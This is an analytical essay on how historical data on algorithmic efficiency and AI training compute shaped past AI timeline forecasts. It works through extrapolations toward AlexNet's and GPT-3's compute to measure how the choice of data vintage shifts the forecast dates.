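None of this measures progress in AI. The PCAST box lists speech recognition, translation and chess among the fields where algorithms had improved, but says the improvement is hard to quantify because so much of it was in quality rather than speed. Forecasters in 2010 had little data on AI tasks beyond Sonas's 2003 estimate that better software supplied 30 of the 70 rating points that chess programs gained each year. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, cited the council's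 statement as an example of "bold claims" about algorithms.

### Grace's survey of six fields

By the end of 2016, forecasters had a proper survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which Grace (2013) compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI (2013) announced it on 2 August 2013, and the surviving copy was last modified on 9 December 2013, so a 2016 test can use it.

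| Domain | Data | Progress | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles) | 190,074 timings from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | About 10% less time a year | Not separated |
| Game playing | Rating lists, tournaments and handicap matches | Chess, 50 Elo points a year; Go, one rank a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Records since the 1970s | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
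| Physics simulation | Examples from a 2004 report to the US Department of Energy | Exponential | About half |
| Operations research | Bixby's tests and others | Mixed-integer problems solved twice as fast each year | All, in tests on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, parsing, translation and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not measured |

Grace concluded that improvements in algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as improvements in hardware. If this compares growth rates, and hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, then improvements in algorithms halve the computing needed every 18 to 36 months.

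The estimates for games are indirect. Grace worked out how many rating points a program gains when its computer becomes faster, subtracted the points that better hardware could explain, and credited the rest to software. The result depends on how many points a hardware doubling adds, and sources disagreed about that number. In Go, a doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, but the gain shrank as programs grew stronger.

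Grace also warned that the survey probably made progress look faster than it was, because people write about problems that have seen large gains. The logic puzzles show how large this effect can be. In the competitions, whose organisers set the problems in advance, solving time fell by 10% a year, which halves it every 6.6 years. The time for one puzzle that another researcher had picked to illustrate progress fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unspecified hardware.

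The machine-learning chapter reports error rates and accuracy, including some of the NIST and PASCAL results, but not the computing needed for a fixed result. It quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on how software for vision and language tends to level off well below human ability. It also quotes an email in which Yann LeCun credited AlexNet's 2012 victory to an established method, a very efficient program for graphics cards and a large dataset. A reader in 2016 could learn from this that something had changed, but couldn't calculate a rate. AI Impacts later added a note that the findings had not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning had sped up.

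Grace suggested running old algorithms on modern hardware as one of the next steps. Nobody published a long series of such results for neural networks until seven years later.

### The first series for neural networks

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared AlexNet with a dozen later image-recognition networks, most of which they retrained from published code. They counted the computing each network needed to match their own version of AlexNet, which had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The count is

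operations per image × images per pass × passes needed.

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold gain in total. Hernandez and Brown estimated the halving time at 16 months.

Giving that rate to a forecaster of 2016 would be a mistake. In the later data, GoogLeNet (2014) is the only network after AlexNet that set a new efficiency record before the 2016 cutoff, with a 4.3-fold gain. Six other networks from 2014 to 2016, including ResNet, set no record. One improvement is consistent with almost any rate, and the halving time is 10 months if measured from AlexNet's paper to GoogLeNet's but 23 months if measured to the end of 2016 with no further improvement.

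Even that improvement is a backfilled value. Papers of the time usually reported a network's final accuracy, not how much training it took to reach AlexNet's level. Someone in 2016 could have retrained the networks, but that would have been a new experiment, not a calculation from public documents. There were isolated efficiency figures, such as one in a 2015 paper on batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range. The paper reported matching an earlier network's accuracy with 14 times less training.

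The 44-fold gain also depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet's training ran for 90 passes through the data, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule by which the newer networks adjust their weights, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

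Some reductions in training cost do not count as algorithmic efficiency under this definition. In a public competition, the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The operations needed for that accuracy fell only about tenfold between ResNet and EfficientNet. The drop in price also reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

### Different rates for different tasks and years

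Later researchers estimated efficiency statistically, without retraining old systems. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted an equation to 231 language models. In simplified form, it is

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

where L measures how badly a model predicts the next word, N_eff is its effective number of parameters, and D_eff is its effective amount of training text. Both effective quantities grow at a constant rate each year even if the real ones stay the same, and that growth represents better algorithms. If the first doubles every T_N months and the second every T_D months, the computing needed halves every

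T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

Ho and colleagues took this approach from a 2022 study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found a halving time of 9 months. Another paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

| Estimate | Task | Years covered | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
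| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at ResNet-50's level | 2015–2019 | 17 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | English to French translation | 2014–2017 | 6 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | up to 2022 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting the next word | 2012–2023 | about 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | recent models | 4.6 months |

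(The 17 months is as printed. A tenfold gain in four years, the figures printed beside it, gives 14 months.)

The halving times in the table fall from 16 months to less than 5, but most of the newer estimates concern other tasks and later years, and nobody has shown that the 44-fold gain was wrong. The closest thing to a revision is the change from 16 to 9 months for image recognition, but Erdil and Besiroglu got the 9-month figure using a different method and newer systems.

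The estimate for language models provides little information about the years before 2017, although its data start in 2012. Ho and colleagues warn that data from before 2017 are sparse, and the earliest model in their set with known training compute is from 2014. When they allowed the rate to change once, at the start of 2017, they found much slower progress before that date than after it. Splitting the data at other years made little difference, so they did not treat this as strong evidence of a speed-up. The overall rate is also uncertain. Their preferred equation gives 6.1 months, and pooling the alternatives gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months.

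A halving time of 7.5 months implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but their data also include no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold. Some methods help only very large models, so a modern method applied to a network the size of those used in 2014 may save much less.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy applied modern methods to a digit-reading network from 1989 and cut its errors by 60%. That result is an improvement in accuracy, so it can't extend any of the series in the table.

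True revisions to efficiency figures come from changes to the training-compute record. Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018, and concluded that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more "effective" compute than in 2012. Epoch AI's newer value for AlphaGo Zero lowers the growth in training compute to about 1,400-fold. The efficiency gain is unchanged, but the growth in effective compute falls to about 35,000-fold.

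### What the thin record cost one forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would match human abilities. Cotra estimated how much computing such a system would need, then projected when developers could afford it, treating better algorithms as a yearly reduction in that amount. The central estimate fell in the 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Cotra's section on algorithms at length. Cotra wrote there that this part of the model had received the least time. Its main source was Hernandez and Brown. Cotra did not examine Grace's survey in detail because it mostly predated the deep learning boom, had little on machine learning, and was hard to convert into the computing needed for a fixed task. A colleague who knew the survey summarised its halving times as 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower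 progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built.

Alexander relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Cotra's model and of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson against figures from Epoch.

| | Growth expected per year | Growth found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
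| Efficiency and computing combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander names algorithmic progress as the main error, and it accounts for about three quarters of the gap in combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Over ten years, 1.3-fold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while threefold annual growth multiplies it by 59,000. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

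Cotra's downward adjustment explains only part of the error. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time means 1.7-fold growth a year, so using it unchanged would have closed about 30% of the gap in efficiency growth. Using Grace's survey would not have corrected the forecast either, since even a 13-month halving time means only 1.9-fold growth. But Hernandez and Brown also reported a much faster gain in translation, 61-fold in three years, and argued that their image-recognition figure was probably too low for the most advanced systems. A range that included translation would have covered the threefold rate.

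The threefold rate is also an estimate. It corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, almost the same as Ho and colleagues' pooled result, which has a very wide interval. Even the slow end of that interval means growth of 45% a year, compared with 30% in the forecast. Astral Codex Ten also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that the model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges that change over time.

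## Checking the reconstruction against forecasts written at the time

One check on the reconstructed vintages is to compare them with the data cited in forecasts written at the time. These forecasts may not cite every series that was available. In 2020, Cotra knew of Grace's survey of algorithmic progress but did not use it, and forecasters in 2010 and 2016 may also have left out data they could have had.

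For each forecast, the researcher notes which data the forecaster cited, how recent the data were, and whether the forecast includes any figure for training compute. A series counts as available only if it was public when the forecaster wrote, so for a July 2009 forecast the researcher uses that date instead of the cutoff at the end of 2010. A missing citation is weak evidence that the forecaster didn't know about a series, because forecasters may not mention data they know well.

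### Three forecasts from around 2010

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, reviewed his predictions at the end of each year. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The main evidence on hardware was a graph of the fastest computers' LINPACK scores over 50 years. The graph extended past 2010 with two machines already partly built and a more speculative 10^18 FLOP/s machine in 2019.

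Legg had compiled the data himself and tried to correct for changes in measurement, so at least one forecaster of the time was willing to build a long series by hand. His graph also shows that a reconstruction of only prices and training compute omits the performance of the fastest computers. The TOP500 list has ranked those computers by LINPACK score twice a year since 1993, and it belongs in both the 2010 and 2016 vintages as a published series.

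The post also mentions a then-recent paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered network, about 100-fold. This was probably the 2009 paper by Raina, Madhavan and Ng, which gives enough detail to estimate that a training run used roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Legg cited only the speed-up. He had concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

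In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct. The review extends the price-performance graphs from *The Singularity Is Near* to 2008 and quotes the speeds of individual machines. For example, Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second, because a graphics card with twice that top speed cost about $500. He also marked as correct a prediction of growing interest in massively parallel neural networks, but gave no figures for their number, size or computation. Neither the computing predictions nor the graphs include training compute.

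In the review, Kurzweil gives the speed of one volunteer computing project as 1,382 petaflops but ranks it behind another with 3.874 petaflops, so the first figure is probably a thousand times too high. The title page is dated October 2010, but the text mentions an announcement from December 2010 and a figure of more than 800 million Facebook users, which Facebook reached in September 2011. A researcher who wants the October 2010 text would need an earlier copy.

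The Uncertain Future was a web application from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Users entered probabilities for separate questions, and the application combined them into a distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. The questions included how long Moore's law would last, how much computing a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war was. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues presented the application in July 2009 in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. According to its front page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the team had gathered expert opinion in semiconductors, biotechnology, global security, AI and neuroscience.

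For AI that copies the brain, the hardware questions amount to a simple condition. If a project has M dollars for computers and a dollar buys a speed of P(t) in year t, the hardware is sufficient once

M × P(t) ≥ B,

where B is the speed needed to simulate a brain. For M, the help text to *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* offered one view that the leading project was unlikely to have more than $10 million. For P, the application told users that computing per dollar had doubled about every 18 months since at least 1960.

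The application was inconsistent about that rate. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years and gives the trend for 1965 to 2007. The help text suggests that a brain simulation might need a computer 10,000 times faster than the best of 2008, which could arrive around 2035. A 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings, which would end in 2035 at two years each or in 2028 at 18 months each. The 2035 date evidently came from the two-year rate, although the application gave users the 18-month rate.

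The condition also leaves out how long the machine would have to run to learn anything, because it compares only speeds. At Kurzweil's price of $1,000 for 10^12 FLOP/s, $10 million buys 10^16 FLOP/s. Running at a third of its top speed for 30 days, that hardware performs 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 300,000 times the estimate for the deep belief network of 2009. A forecaster could therefore know the prices and the likely budget and still not know how much computation researchers were using.

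In 2009, Rayhawk and colleagues also listed the serious forecasting they knew of on single aspects of AI, which covered the future cost of computing, the development of chess programs and the economic impact of robots. The list doesn't include the computation used to train AI systems. Because they had searched for such work at the time, their list is better evidence of what existed then than a search made today.

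### Forecasts from 2014 to 2016

Computing per dollar was still the usual measure in 2014. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), the interviewer called it the economically important form of Moore's law. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) modelled when it would become possible to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer. A copy of an adult brain would already contain what the person had learned, so this route to AI gives a forecaster little reason to think about training compute.

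The best-known book of the period was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom gave the speed of the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, as 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and wrote that ordinary computers had become ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, doubling about every two years. In a table of results in games, he wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players less than two years after the book came out.

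*Superintelligence* contains one estimate of a quantity similar to training compute. Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The estimate is for a hypothetical search, and Bostrom didn't compare it with the computation behind any existing AI system.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published several posts on AI in 2016. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. He reached this estimate by judgement, in consultation with technical advisers, rather than by extrapolating a data series. One adviser was Dario Amodei, who had worked on Baidu's Deep Speech 2 and later co-wrote *AI and compute*. The data cited in the posts can't show how much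 Amodei's knowledge of training runs influenced the estimate.

The two official reports of 2016 covered hardware in less detail. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, reported that the best error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. It named more powerful computers as one cause of recent progress but didn't measure their contribution. It also agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, written by a panel convened by Stanford University and published in September, discussed eight areas of city life. The panel credited cloud computing and online data with helping machine learning but, like the White House report, gave no data series for these factors.

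The data in these forecasts were often a year or two old. Kurzweil's graphs ended in 2008, and the White House used the 2015 ImageNet result even though the 2016 result, 3.0%, had come out about two weeks earlier. If a test gives a forecasting method every figure published through the last day of the year, the method has newer data than most forecasters used.

### Which series the forecasters cited

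In the table, "cited" means that the forecast gives a rate of change or values for several dates. Open Philanthropy has no column because its estimate did not come from a stated set of data.

| Series | Legg, 2009 | Kurzweil, 2010 | The Uncertain Future, 2009 | Bostrom, 2014 | White House, 2016 | Stanford, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest computers | Cited | Cited | One date only | One date only | Available, not cited | Available, not cited |
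| Price of computing | Available, not cited | Cited | Cited | Cited | Available, not cited | Available, not cited |
| AI performance | Available, not cited | Single results | Available, not cited | Cited | Cited | Available, not cited |
| Network sizes in the deep learning textbook | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available | Available, not cited | Available, not cited |
| Training compute | Derivable, not cited | Derivable, not cited | Derivable, not cited | Derivable, not cited | Derivable, not cited | Derivable, not cited |

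None of the forecasts in the table gives a figure for the compute used to train a real system. Legg, Kurzweil, The Uncertain Future and Bostrom followed the speed or price of the best machines, but the official reports did not.

Those four cases are not independent. The Uncertain Future quoted both Kurzweil and Bostrom to its users, and Legg's post discusses Kurzweil's claim that growth in computing power was itself speeding up. The forecasts are also famous, and an obscure conference paper or forum post might contain the calculation they left out.

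The forecasts share a method as well as sources. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom all estimated the brain's computing performance and used it to work out when human-level AI might arrive. A brain's performance is a speed, so it is natural to compare it with a machine's speed. Price also matters because somebody has to pay for the machine. Moravec argued in 1998 that the best supercomputers were already close to the power of a brain, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheaper computing.

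This comparison leaves out the computation needed to train a system, which was far harder to supply in Cotra's 2020 forecast. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 summary of the forecast, Cotra assumed that a human-level system would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run. A Japanese supercomputer was already ten times faster than that. But the lowest of Cotra's three main estimates for training such a system was 10^30 FLOP, which would have taken the same supercomputer about 300,000 years.

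### Unavailable, or overlooked?

The record on training compute may be empty because the data were unavailable in practice, scattered over papers that few forecasters read and that often omitted the machine's name or the training time. Forecasters could also have had access to the figures and failed to look. Which explanation is right affects what we can conclude from a test. A bad forecast was partly bad luck if the data were out of reach, but if forecasters failed to look, the trend would have helped anyone who thought to look for it.

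It's hard to blame the forecasters of 2010. Legg probably had a suitable paper, but he had a reason to ignore the total, because researchers were training networks on a single graphics card, far below what a large budget could have bought. A derived series would also have added little. It would have shown training compute doubling about every two years, not far from the one to two years in the published price series, so prices were a tolerable substitute.

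By 2016, hardware prices were no longer a good substitute for data on training compute. Performance per dollar on graphics cards was doubling every two to three years, while training compute was doubling every three to eight months. Engineers at Baidu and Nvidia had also published totals or ratios for individual systems. The 2016 evidence therefore suggests that outside forecasters failed to look for the data, probably because they were still relying on prices, which had worked well enough before. The evidence isn't proof, because nobody has documented an outsider who tried the calculation before the cutoff and either managed it or gave up.

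Internal documents from AI laboratories could further clarify what data forecasters could get. A slide or hardware request from 2015 or 2016 might chart the training compute of several systems. Outsiders could have made the same chart if its author used only published papers, but figures from colleagues or unpublished training records would strengthen the case that the data was unavailable to them. Forecasters' letters or emails would also help, for example if they showed that a laboratory had refused a request for its training times. Lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public, so more evidence of this kind may appear.

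Later recollections are easier to find but are much weaker evidence. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that building human-level AI would take vast amounts of computing, and had begun to calculate how much. If the date is right, this work began just after the 2016 cutoff, but a three-month error in memory would put it before the cutoff. OpenAI was also responding to a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk when it wrote this, and its need for money was part of the dispute.

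Amodei has said in interviews that he noticed at Baidu, around 2014, that speech recognisers kept improving with larger networks, more data and longer training. His account fits the Deep Speech papers, but it is about how one kind of system responded to more computation, not how fast training compute was growing across the field. Interviewers also seek out people whose early hunches proved right, so they are unlikely to ask someone who plotted training compute in 2015 and decided that it didn't matter.

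Even a forecast from the time can contain a recollection. Legg wrote in a post at the end of 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for the past ten years. The post is good evidence of what he thought in 2009, but a researcher would need a document from 1999 to date the forecast to that year.

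## Measuring how much the vintage changes a forecast

A forecaster at the end of 2016 who relied on hardware prices would have expected training compute to double about every two years, while figures in public papers implied that it was doubling every few months. To measure how much such a difference matters, a researcher runs the same forecasting rule on each set of data, changes nothing else, and reports the gap between the forecast dates.

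### One rule for every run

All the forecasts in this section assume steady growth and use the same rule:

years until the target = log₂(target ÷ start) × doubling time in years.

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. An eightfold increase takes three doublings, or six years if each takes two.

If two runs share a start and a target, the gap between their forecast dates is the number of doublings multiplied by the difference between their doubling times, so it grows with the distance to the target. A target ten times larger adds 3.3 doublings, which widens the gap between a run with a 24-month doubling time and one with a 5.3-month doubling time by 5.2 years.

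The targets are the training compute of GPT-3 and of AlexNet, both chosen with hindsight. Nobody in 2016 had a reason to ask when a training run would reach 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The targets serve only to compare sets of data, so an extrapolation that reaches GPT-3's training compute near May 2020 should not count as a prediction of GPT-3.

### From Deep Speech 2 to GPT-3

The 2016 case starts from Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser described in December 2015. *AI and compute* puts its training compute at 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 appeared on 28 May 2020, and Epoch AI lists it at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The ratio is about 11,900, or 13.5 doublings.

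| Data behind the doubling time | Doubling time | Forecast date for GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published price series | 24 months | January 2043 |
| Derivable series, AlexNet to Deep Speech 2 | 6.3 months | January 2023 |
| Truncated later data, fit for 2010–2016 | 5.3 months | December 2021 |
| OpenAI's series of 2018 | 3.4 months | October 2019 |

The published and truncated data give dates 21 years apart. The last row comes closest to the real date, but a forecaster in 2016 couldn't have used it, because OpenAI's series includes systems from 2017.

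A researcher can also fix the date and compare the forecast amounts of compute, which avoids choosing a target in FLOP. For 28 May 2020, a two-year doubling time gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 2,500 times less than GPT-3 used. The forecast is too low by a factor of 11 with the 5.3-month doubling time and too high by a factor of about 5 with the 3.4-month doubling time.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months for the 5.3-month figure. Applying the rule to that interval gives a range from May 2020 to July 2025, with GPT-3's actual date just inside the early end. OpenAI published no interval for its 3.4-month figure. Sevilla and colleagues found an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months for the same period, which gives a range from February 2019 to December 2022 that also includes GPT-3's actual date.

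Two sets of truncated later data can also give different forecasts. The 7.4-month doubling time from Epoch AI's larger table, also for 2010 to 2016, moves the forecast from December 2021 to April 2024.

The newest data would be even less suitable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models, but that trend begins in 2020, so it contains nothing a forecaster in 2016 could have known. A 2016 forecast using that rate would still look sensible, putting GPT-3's compute in October 2021.

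### How the starting point changes the dates

The starting value of 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP is OpenAI's estimate from 2018, so a strict 2016 run needs a value derived from sources available by then. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports a speed of about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 16 graphics processors and training times of three to five days, which gives 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. It also says that training on one processor would take three to six weeks. At the reported 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per processor, that gives only 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The two ranges may differ because the team trained some models on 8 processors and others on 16.

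Starting from the lowest of these values adds 2.3 doublings, which delays the forecast by a year if each doubling takes 5.3 months and by four and a half years if each takes two years. The same error in a starting value therefore shifts the forecast more when growth is slow.

Google's translation system of September 2016 is an equally reasonable starting point and is closer to the cutoff. Its estimated compute without OpenAI's later multiplier is about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, 10.5 doublings below GPT-3.

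| Doubling time | From Deep Speech 2 | From Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | January 2043 | October 2037 |
| 5.3 months | December 2021 | May 2021 |
| 5.3 months, with its interval | May 2020 to July 2025 | February 2020 to March 2024 |
| 3.4 months | October 2019 | September 2019 |

Starting from Google's system instead of Deep Speech 2 moves the slowest forecast by more than five years and the fastest by less than a month. Google's system used eight times as much compute and came out less than ten months later, which is one doubling every 3.2 months. The fastest forecast assumes a doubling every 3.4 months, so the later start barely changes it. The slowest assumes one every two years, and at that rate an eightfold increase would have taken six years.

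The starting value for the translation system depends on which training stages are counted and whether OpenAI's multiplier is applied. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about six days of basic training and three more of refinement, and the figure of 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP covers both. Google left the refinement out of its experiments on production data. Counting only the six days lowers the starting value to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP and adds 0.6 of a doubling. Applying OpenAI's multiplier removes five doublings. With it, the two-year doubling time gives November 2027 and the 5.3-month doubling time gives March 2019.

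### From 2009 to AlexNet

For the 2010 case, the starting level and growth rate of training compute both come from the 2022 dataset. Its fitted line for 1952 to 2009 ends at 2 × 10^14 FLOP, with compute doubling every 21.3 months. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 2,350 times as much, or 11.2 doublings. At the fitted growth rate, compute would reach AlexNet's level after 19.9 years, around 2030, but AlexNet appeared in 2012.

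The interval for the doubling time, 16.2 to 31.3 months, gives a range of dates from early 2025 to early 2039. Even the earliest of these is more than 12 years after the real date. The interval reflects how precisely the data determine the slope of the old trend. It doesn't allow for a change in the trend or for one system lying far above the line.

The fitted line describes an average system, while AlexNet was exceptionally large for its time. Starting from individual systems gives very different dates at the same 21.3-month rate.

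| Starting point | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings to AlexNet | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted level, end of 2009 | 2 × 10^14 | 11.2 | About 2030 |
| Deep belief network, June 2009, Epoch AI's value | 1.0 × 10^15 | 8.9 | Early 2025 |
| Same network, rough estimate from 2009 details | 3 × 10^16 | 4.0 | Mid-2016 |
| Speech-recognition language model, September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 3.1 | April 2016 |
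| Language model SB-LM, June 2007 | 1.4 × 10^18 | −1.6 | Already passed |

The second and third rows describe the same network, but their estimates differ thirtyfold, which moves the forecast by almost nine years. The later dataset gives the worse forecast here, although that doesn't show which estimate is right.

In the last row, which includes the language models of 2007, training compute had already passed AlexNet's level. The rule therefore gives a negative number of years, and a forecaster with those values would have needed a different target.

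### Splitting the gap into three parts

A forecast can miss because nobody had compiled the right data, because the data were later revised, or because the world changed. Orphanides and van Norden separated similar causes of error in output gap estimates by changing one factor at a time. They truncated the final data at each quarter, and for some models they also computed estimates that used no data from later quarters except through parameters fitted to the whole sample. Comparing the two sets of estimates isolated the effect of re-estimating the model.

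A similar sequence works for training compute:

1. Run the rule with the rate from a published series, then with the rate from a derivable series. The difference is the effect of unavailable data, meaning data that nobody had put together.
2. Replace the derivable rate with the one from truncated later data. The difference is the effect of revised data.
3. Compare that forecast with the date the target system appeared. The difference comes from what happened after the cutoff, including any real change in the trend.

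For 2010, the published and derivable rates were so close that a two-year doubling time can stand for both, so the first part is zero. Starting from the fitted 2009 level, that rate gives a forecast of May 2032.

| Years by which the forecast was too late | AlexNet, from the level of 2009 | GPT-3, from Deep Speech 2 | GPT-3, from Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable data | 0 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
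| Revised data | 2.5 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| After the cutoff | 17.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 19.6 | 22.6 | 17.4 |

(The derivable rate is 6.3 months for the second column and 5.1 months for the third, because each series ends with the system that starts the forecast. A negative number means that the revision made the forecast earlier data gave worse.)

In the 2016 case, most of the gap comes from using price data instead of a training-compute series. This is true for either starting point and for any derivable rate between three and eight months.

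Revised data have a small effect in 2016, and even the direction of that effect is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's 7.4 months instead of 5.3 changes the 1.1 years in the second column to −1.2.

The third row mixes changes in the general trend with the exceptional size of the target systems, so it needs a further split. For AlexNet, the researcher can rerun the rule with the post-2010 rate of one doubling every 5.3 months. Starting from the 2009 level, the projection then reaches AlexNet's compute in December 2014. The faster trend therefore accounts for 14.9 of the 17.1 years, and AlexNet's position above the average accounts for the other 2.2.

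The result is different for GPT-3. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives a doubling time of 6.7 months for all systems from 2016 to 2022, slightly slower than the 5.3 months for 2010 to 2016. Extrapolating from Deep Speech 2 at the slower rate would have put GPT-3's compute in mid-2023, 1.6 years later than at the faster rate. The change in trend therefore pushed the forecast later, and GPT-3 arrived early because it was so far above the trend. Deep Speech 2 used about 9 times the compute at the end of the 2010–2016 trend line, while GPT-3 used about 90 times the compute on the same line extended to 2020. The slowdown may not be real, since the interval for the later doubling time is 4.9 to 10.0 months, which includes 5.3.

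The parts are the same size in any order only because each column keeps one starting value. Suppose a researcher moves from Deep Speech 2 and a two-year rate to the translation system and a 5.3-month rate. If the rate is changed first, it accounts for 21.1 years of the change in the forecast and the start accounts for half a year. If the start is changed first, it accounts for 5.2 years and the rate for 16.4. A report that changes both should give the split for each order.

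### The date of the outcome can change too

So far, the release dates of AlexNet and GPT-3 have served as proxies for when training compute first reached their levels. The date each level was first reached also depends on the vintage. In Epoch AI's table, an unsupervised image network from July 2012 used 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, more than AlexNet used two months later. If the 2007 language models are included, compute reached AlexNet's level another five years earlier.

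The AlphaGo Zero estimate from about 2022 puts training compute at GPT-3's level in October 2017, so even the 3.4-month forecast was two years too late. Under Epoch AI's much lower new estimate, GPT-3 is the first system in the table to reach that level, so the same forecast was more than seven months too early.

### Why these tests cannot rank forecasting methods

The 2016 case shows that the choice between counting operations in papers and following hardware prices would have mattered a great deal, but it can't show whether counting operations forecasts better in general.

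The first problem is that there are only two test dates. If two methods are equally good and the dates are independent, the same method wins at both dates half the time. With six dates, the chance that one method wins at all of them falls to 3%. The two dates here also aren't independent, since the deep learning boom followed 2010 and was under way in 2016. Any method that tends to predict fast growth would have done well at both. With a cutoff in 1980 or 1990, the same method would have forecast much too high, because training compute went on doubling about every two years for decades.

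Economists have made this kind of comparison over a much longer record. When Croushore and Stark scored their forecasts against two other definitions of the true outcome, the typical errors with vintage and revised data still differed by no more than 0.05 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Within individual five-year periods, however, the errors differed by around 0.2 points, so a researcher who looked at only one or two of those periods could easily have reported a difference that the full record doesn't support.

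The second problem is the small number of systems. The fits for 1952–2009 and 2010–2016 use 19 and 20 systems, and the line through the later group accounts for only 55% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. The later group's doubling time is 5.3 months, compared with 3.7 months for 2012 to 2017, or 2.3 and 3.2 doublings per year. If the two samples are treated as independent, the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 for the difference, so the rates differ by only 1.3 standard errors. This calculation is rough because the samples share some systems.

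Twenty values may also amount to fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. Costa measured this in the August 2026 record with

effective number of sources = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …),

where each s is one source's share of the measurements. Because one programme dominates that record, its 16 sources have an effective number of only 1.85. A series of training compute in which one compiler made most of the estimates has the same weakness, because a wrong assumption about chip utilisation would affect many values at once.

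More cutoff dates would help, provided the forecasts don't all cover the same few years. It would also help to score each method on many systems chosen by a fixed rule, instead of one famous target per date.

### A checklist for judging a reconstruction

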